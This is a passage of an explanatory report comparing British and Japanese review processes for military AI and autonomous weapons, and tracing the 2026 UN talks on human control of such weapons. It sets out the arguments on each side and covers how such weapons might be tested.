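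The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook that the law firm Burges Salmon says gives suppliers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examines practical problems in applying JSP 936. According to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, the report suggests that assurance methods need more development.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

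Britain's policy is to keep "meaningful human control" over AI through "context-appropriate human involvement", which does not always require a person to approve each attack. For every setting in which troops will use a system, the project must state where people exercise control and who is accountable, and it must review this when the setting changes. A sailor might only need to switch on and watch a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, while a person might have to confirm every target for a drone near a village.

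The ministry declines to list forbidden kinds of system because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers can modify it to comply. This makes the British system better suited to modifying weapons than to rejecting them.

### The 2026 debate over who chooses targets

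In early 2026, the British government said publicly that it had "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". It also said that people must be involved, to a degree that suits the situation, when a weapon finds, chooses and attacks targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Britain could therefore own a weapon that selects its own targets, which would be autonomous under the US definition, and still deny having a "fully" autonomous one.

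In February the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems because it considered them outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* ("Autonomous weapons, the UK opens up to killing without human control"). In late May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove humans from the process when necessary, since its adversaries would not accept the same limits. The Greek news site in.gr reported that he considered this consistent with existing policy and cited British missile systems that already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. Officials were considering lifting the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

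Carns was probably right about the wording, since "context-appropriate" is loose enough to cover what he described. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, has noted that Britain already operates Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends against missiles and aircraft. His argument about adversaries is strongest for such weapons, because a ship could be lost while waiting for approval. It is weaker for a drone that spends 20 minutes looking for vehicles, where a person with a working link has time to check. Jamming can remove that link, but the drone may still mistake an ambulance for a target, however little restraint the enemy shows.

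David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, argues for more autonomy on different grounds. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which cites a Guardian interview, he now believes that AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate, whether the identification is correct and whether civilians would die. People would supervise the weapon, a role known as being "on the loop", and would design the moral rules it follows.

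Testers could at least check this proposal by having officers and military lawyers judge several hundred recorded scenes, then comparing the software's decisions with theirs. But the law requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against an attack's military advantage, which can change during a flight. For example, a bridge matters less once the enemy column has crossed it, but a drone without a communications link would not have that information.

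Opponents worry about accountability as well as mistakes. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, warned that less human oversight could put significant pressure on the legal rules for responsibility, predictability and the protection of civilians, TecnoAndroid reports. The same article mentions a Ukrainian drone that hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May, possibly because of Russian jamming. Other critics went too far when they told Computer Weekly that faster AI targeting would inevitably kill more civilians, because better information could also prevent some mistaken attacks. However, an army that attacks many more targets at the same error rate will make more mistakes.

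In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Records of this harm matter for testing as well as accountability, because under JSP 936 a team may argue that its AI is at least as safe as the people or equipment it replaces. Without reliable records of how often British attacks harm civilians now, nobody can make that comparison for a weapon that chooses targets.

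Britain does not appear to have announced that it will relax its policy. In a parliamentary answer, the defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, repeated that people must be involved when troops use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed an agreement in August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces deploy AI. JSP 936 already requires much of this testing within the ministry, so it may be more useful to demand openness about whether projects carry it out.

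### Japan's three steps

In June 2025, Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced guidelines on AI in military equipment. He said Japan needed AI because of new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population, according to his ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*. The guidelines, *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), apply to equipment that uses machine learning, from the first concept to the end of development.

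The first step is **sorting projects by risk**. If the AI's output does not affect any part of the system that has destructive power, the project is low-risk and the office running it does its own assessment. Software that predicts when an engine needs repair would probably count as low-risk, but a weapon's targeting software would not.

Reviewers, including legal experts, carry out **the legal and policy review** before the project starts. They check whether the concept distinguishes military from civilian targets, prevents excessive civilian harm and allows for precautions up to the attack itself. They also reject any lethal autonomous weapon that "operates completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels any project that fails the review.

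How much this refusal covers depends on the word "completely". The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons* describes it as covering weapons whose AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. The guideline itself is arguably narrower, since an officer who sets the search area and orders the launch has some involvement. Reviewers have to decide whether this involvement amounts to "an appropriate level of human judgment", a phrase similar to the American one and just as hard to measure. The ministry may also revise the rule as international discussions develop.

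**The technical review** applies to projects that pass. Ministry staff who specialise in AI assess seven requirements, including clear human responsibility, safeguards against operators relying too much on the system, reliability and safety. They do this before the project begins and again before design approval, testing and operational use. The check before testing is the most relevant to live fire, because a US prototype can release munitions before any senior review. However, the guideline sets no maximum error rate.

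The Japan Times has pointed out two weaknesses. Ministry officials screen their own ministry's projects, and the reviews depend on how much data companies are willing to disclose. The technical reviewers can consult outside experts but do not have to. They are also likely to face pressure to work quickly. In September 2026 a ministry official warned that Japanese forces would struggle to cooperate with the US military if they could not keep up with it, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry still wants to keep people involved while using AI as much as possible.

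### The same drone in both systems

The example in the table is a hypothetical loitering munition that searches a five-by-five-kilometre area for armoured vehicles. Its operator watches the video and can abort, but attacks do not require the operator's approval. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps searching and attacking for up to 20 minutes. The outcomes in the table are inferences from the two countries' published rules, since neither government has announced a ruling on such a weapon.

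| Step | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Passes to risk assessment, because no type of weapon is banned in advance | Probably stopped or changed, because nobody can intervene after jamming |
| Risk rating | Probably severe or critical, so a top official or a minister decides | High-risk, if it survives the legal and policy review |
| Legal review | May pass with limits, such as use only where there are no civilians | The concept must allow lawful use; Article 36 also applies |
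| Design | Changed to add limits on area, time and targets | Changed to give the operator timely control |
| First live firing | Passes if the range's safety rules allow it; JSP 936 has no separate AI review at this point | Stopped if it fails the technical review before testing |
| Fielding | Stopped if the evidence is too weak for the risk | Stopped if it fails the last technical review |
| Later update | Has to pass tests of old and new behaviour | Outside the guideline once development has ended |

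The drone's behaviour after jamming would cause the most trouble. A strict Japanese reviewer would cancel the project, while a lenient one might accept that an officer had chosen the square and the time limit. The drone would be much more likely to pass if its makers reprogrammed it to break off when it lost its link. In Britain, they might be able to keep the original behaviour by restricting the drone to places such as a closed stretch of desert, provided the evidence supported it there.

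If the makers instead had the operator approve every target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous in the United States and would not need senior review. In Japan it would still be high-risk and need every technical review, because the AI's output would still influence what the warhead hits. The Japanese approach takes more work, but it accounts for the possibility that an operator may simply approve whatever the software suggests.

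## The UN talks on human control of autonomous weapons

Britain and Japan could reach different decisions on the same drone because no treaty sets common rules for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

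### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). States that want binding rules hope to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which would bind only the countries that joined it.

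The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks, and they are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. But a state that wants no new rules has little reason to compromise. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) found that several great powers consistently oppose regulation, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these patterns make it harder for states to trade concessions, which consensus talks normally depend on.

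States can also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. A group of them did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than a CCW protocol, but it would probably not cover many of the countries now testing these weapons.

Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. One example is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. It would prohibit the use of any such weapon whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States would also have to make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it could destroy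 or disable itself.

### The text before and after the last session

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group for three years. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day. Three weeks later The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards on the last day. According to RTVI, they did this during about 15 hours of closed talks, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room.

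The table compares the December text with the drafts from July to early September and with the adopted report. Its sources for the later drafts are *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Its main source for the final changes is Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

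| Clause | December 2025 | July to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Traceable and explainable operation | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Human check of targets chosen by AI | Absent, though a person had to assess legal obligations | Not mentioned by the ICRC or Human Rights Watch | Removed, according to The Washington Post |
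| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | Included | References removed |
| Deactivation | Included, with self-destruction as an alternative | Included | Not among the removals listed by Human Rights Watch |

The first press claim, about predictable and reliable operation, is well supported, though the wording has a longer history than the press reports suggest. In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the December text left out an earlier clause requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The requirement was back by July. In den Bosch kept the paragraph in his revised draft of 3 September, and a United Nations transcript shows one delegation still welcoming the requirement late in the session. This fits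 the report of a deletion at the very end, as does Austria's complaint the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

The claim about human verification is harder to confirm. RTVI describes a rule requiring a person to check AI-chosen targets before a strike, while Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* limits the rule to "certain" targets. No such rule appears in the December text or in Human Rights Watch's list of removals, and a campaign group is unlikely to have missed its removal. A rule covering every target would also have contradicted the report's subject, since the experts were defining weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

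The Post's sources may have been describing the human assessment of legal obligations, or a narrower clause that states added and then dropped. States discussed the paragraphs on human control informally on the evening of 3 September, and could have made both changes then.

In a late clarification on 4 September, In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with an unused autonomous mode would therefore count. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If the software picks objects from a class, such as any tank, the weapon meets the definition. US policy makes a similar distinction but is less clear about whether a mode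 that nobody plans to use counts.

### What the removed clauses would have asked of testers

Predictability and reliability need different tests. Suppose two drones each choose correctly on 95 of 100 flights. One fails at random, and the other only when there is snow on the target. They are equally reliable on those flights, but the second is more predictable, so a commander can avoid using it in snow. To test predictability, an officer could write down before each flight what the drone will attack or leave alone, and the team could compare the forecast with the result. By the calculation used earlier for test firings, 59 correct forecasts in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such forecasts are wrong.

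A reliability requirement would have meant measuring error rates under varied conditions, but the drafters set no maximum rate, so each state could still have chosen its own. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that several states wanted the text to say "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, partly because others kept asking what standard the words implied.

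Traceability would require a programme to keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision. Britain told the meeting that the term covers the history of an AI system, its data and the logic behind its output. If a munition attacked a bus, testers should be able to find out which version of the model it carried, what the developers had trained that version on and what the munition detected before the attack.

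A learned model is harder to explain, but testers could check whether an explanation is useful by giving it to half of a group of operators and seeing whether they predict the weapon's next choices better than the other half.

Requiring a human check of "certain" targets would have meant that a person or the software had to decide which targets needed one. If the software must request a check when civilians are nearby, it first has to recognise them as civilians, and the same fault may cause it to miss them and fail to make the request. Testers would need scenarios both with and without a need for a check. They would also have to cut the communications link just after the software requested a check and confirm that the weapon held fire.

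The clause on ethics would have been the hardest to test. A programme can show that someone considered how a drone should treat a soldier who may be surrendering, but flight tests cannot prove that the chosen behaviour is right.

Removing the references to design and development may matter most for test ranges, because most testing happens before anyone uses the weapon in combat. The removal makes it easier for a government to argue that the rules apply only to use. However, In den Bosch told states in September that the adopted measures cover various stages of a weapon's life, and the Article 36 duty to review new weapons begins while a state is still studying them.

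States also disagreed about testing in realistic conditions. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to mention realistic simulations, and Ukraine argued that these had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough. Britain's proposal is reasonable for a simple weapon, but developers of a weapon that uses a learned model will rarely have enough evidence without simulations.

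The deletions have no immediate legal effect, because the report was never binding. According to In den Bosch's summary, people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. It is hard to see how a government could show this without testing whether the weapon is predictable. But a state that tested poorly could now more easily claim to have met the standard.

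### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", while US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main difference is that control means being able to influence what a weapon does, while judgment means having made a sound decision to use it.

Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. It argues that states should not permit weapons without meaningful human control, including those that require only "nominal human input". An operator who presses a button without knowing what is in the search area would not have meaningful control.

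In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States argued that weapons should carry out what their commanders intend, and that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. This argument has some force, because direct control doesn't guarantee good judgment. A pilot can steer a bomb all the way to its target and still hit the wrong building. More accurate guidance software could reduce the pilot's control while bringing the result closer to what the commander wanted.

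Both sides might accept the earlier example of an officer who studies an area and then sends a munition to hunt for radars there, if the limits are tight enough for the officer to foresee the effects. They would disagree more if the munition searched a whole district for several hours. For testers, judgment depends mostly on what the officer knew before launch. Control also depends on whether the weapon stays within its limits and, if it has a communications link, obeys an order to stop.

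The expert group first combined the phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", then changed this to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both nouns, since software can also exercise control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

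Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the report for leaving a gap when jamming cuts a drone's link, since only human decisions made before launch count at that point. Limits on area and time would reduce the danger, but the drone could still choose the wrong vehicle within those limits.

### The arguments over binding rules

The ICRC wants binding rules that go further than the experts' text. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals or armed groups would acquire them.

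Its other main proposal is to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and may be full of civilians an hour later. The limit would protect civilians. It would also make testing easier, because a camera can show what a vehicle is much better than what it is being used for. But armies could no longer use these weapons against lorries and buildings that an enemy had taken over.

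Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Supporters also worry that nobody will be accountable for a machine's mistake, since the law of war places duties on states and people.

The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Russia told the other states in September that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war seeks to prevent, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The most persuasive version of this argument is that a fixed rule might forbid a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace. Settling that question would require comparing the weapon's error rate with the soldiers'.

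Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the US and Russian argument is fairly strong against a new ban that only repeats this. It is weaker against the regulations, because the law of war gives no time limit for a search and does not require a stop button. In a speech to the UN on 22 September, President Trump also raised a political objection, rejecting any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI, RTVI reports.

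In a 2022 paper for the talks, China described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five features: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An "acceptable" one may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time.

This distinction is appealing because it would allow defensive guns and other supervised weapons while ruling out the most alarming designs. But if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost nothing would qualify. The drones in the reported Bakhmut trial apparently did not learn during the mission, so they might escape the ban, but they would not be acceptable either because nobody could recall or suspend them. A jammed drone with a frozen model would also fit neither category. China's brief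 statement after the experts finished supported further work on rules by consensus.

### What the Review Conference decided

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Review Conference, which takes place every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Greek news site InfoCom cited diplomats who said that Russia's objections over procedure had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

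The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the members chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

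The change of verb lets opponents take part without accepting that a treaty will follow. The new mandate still goes further than the last one, which asked only for "elements" of a possible instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) records.

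Support for a treaty is broad, but the number of supporters depends on what states are asked to support. In September, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 CCW members, backed negotiations based on the experts' work. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Either number would win an ordinary vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

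Test programmes therefore have no new international rules to follow until at least 2028. Even if the group recommends a protocol then, all the members would have to agree to adopt it, and governments would then have to join it. The removed clauses could return during this work, because the experts adopted their report without prejudice to later discussions.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has promoted voluntary commitments as an alternative to a treaty. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and published a revised version that November. The declaration covers all military AI, from weapons to office software.

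States that endorse the declaration agree to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses, throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or is continually updated, they should check that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. For a loitering munition, this would mean testing the abort command as thoroughly as the attack, including when the communications link is weak or broken.

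Almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, including Britain and Japan but not Russia or China. These endorsements date from the Biden administration, so they are weak evidence of how actively governments support the declaration now. The Trump administration's position in Geneva does not necessarily contradict it, since a government can favour testing and still oppose an international rule about it. But the Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be "traceable" and "reliable", two standards that are no longer in the UN text.

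The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors or penalties. It sets no error rate or number of trials. It also does not require governments to publish their test results, so if a country fielded a drone whose abort command had failed in tests, other governments might never find out.
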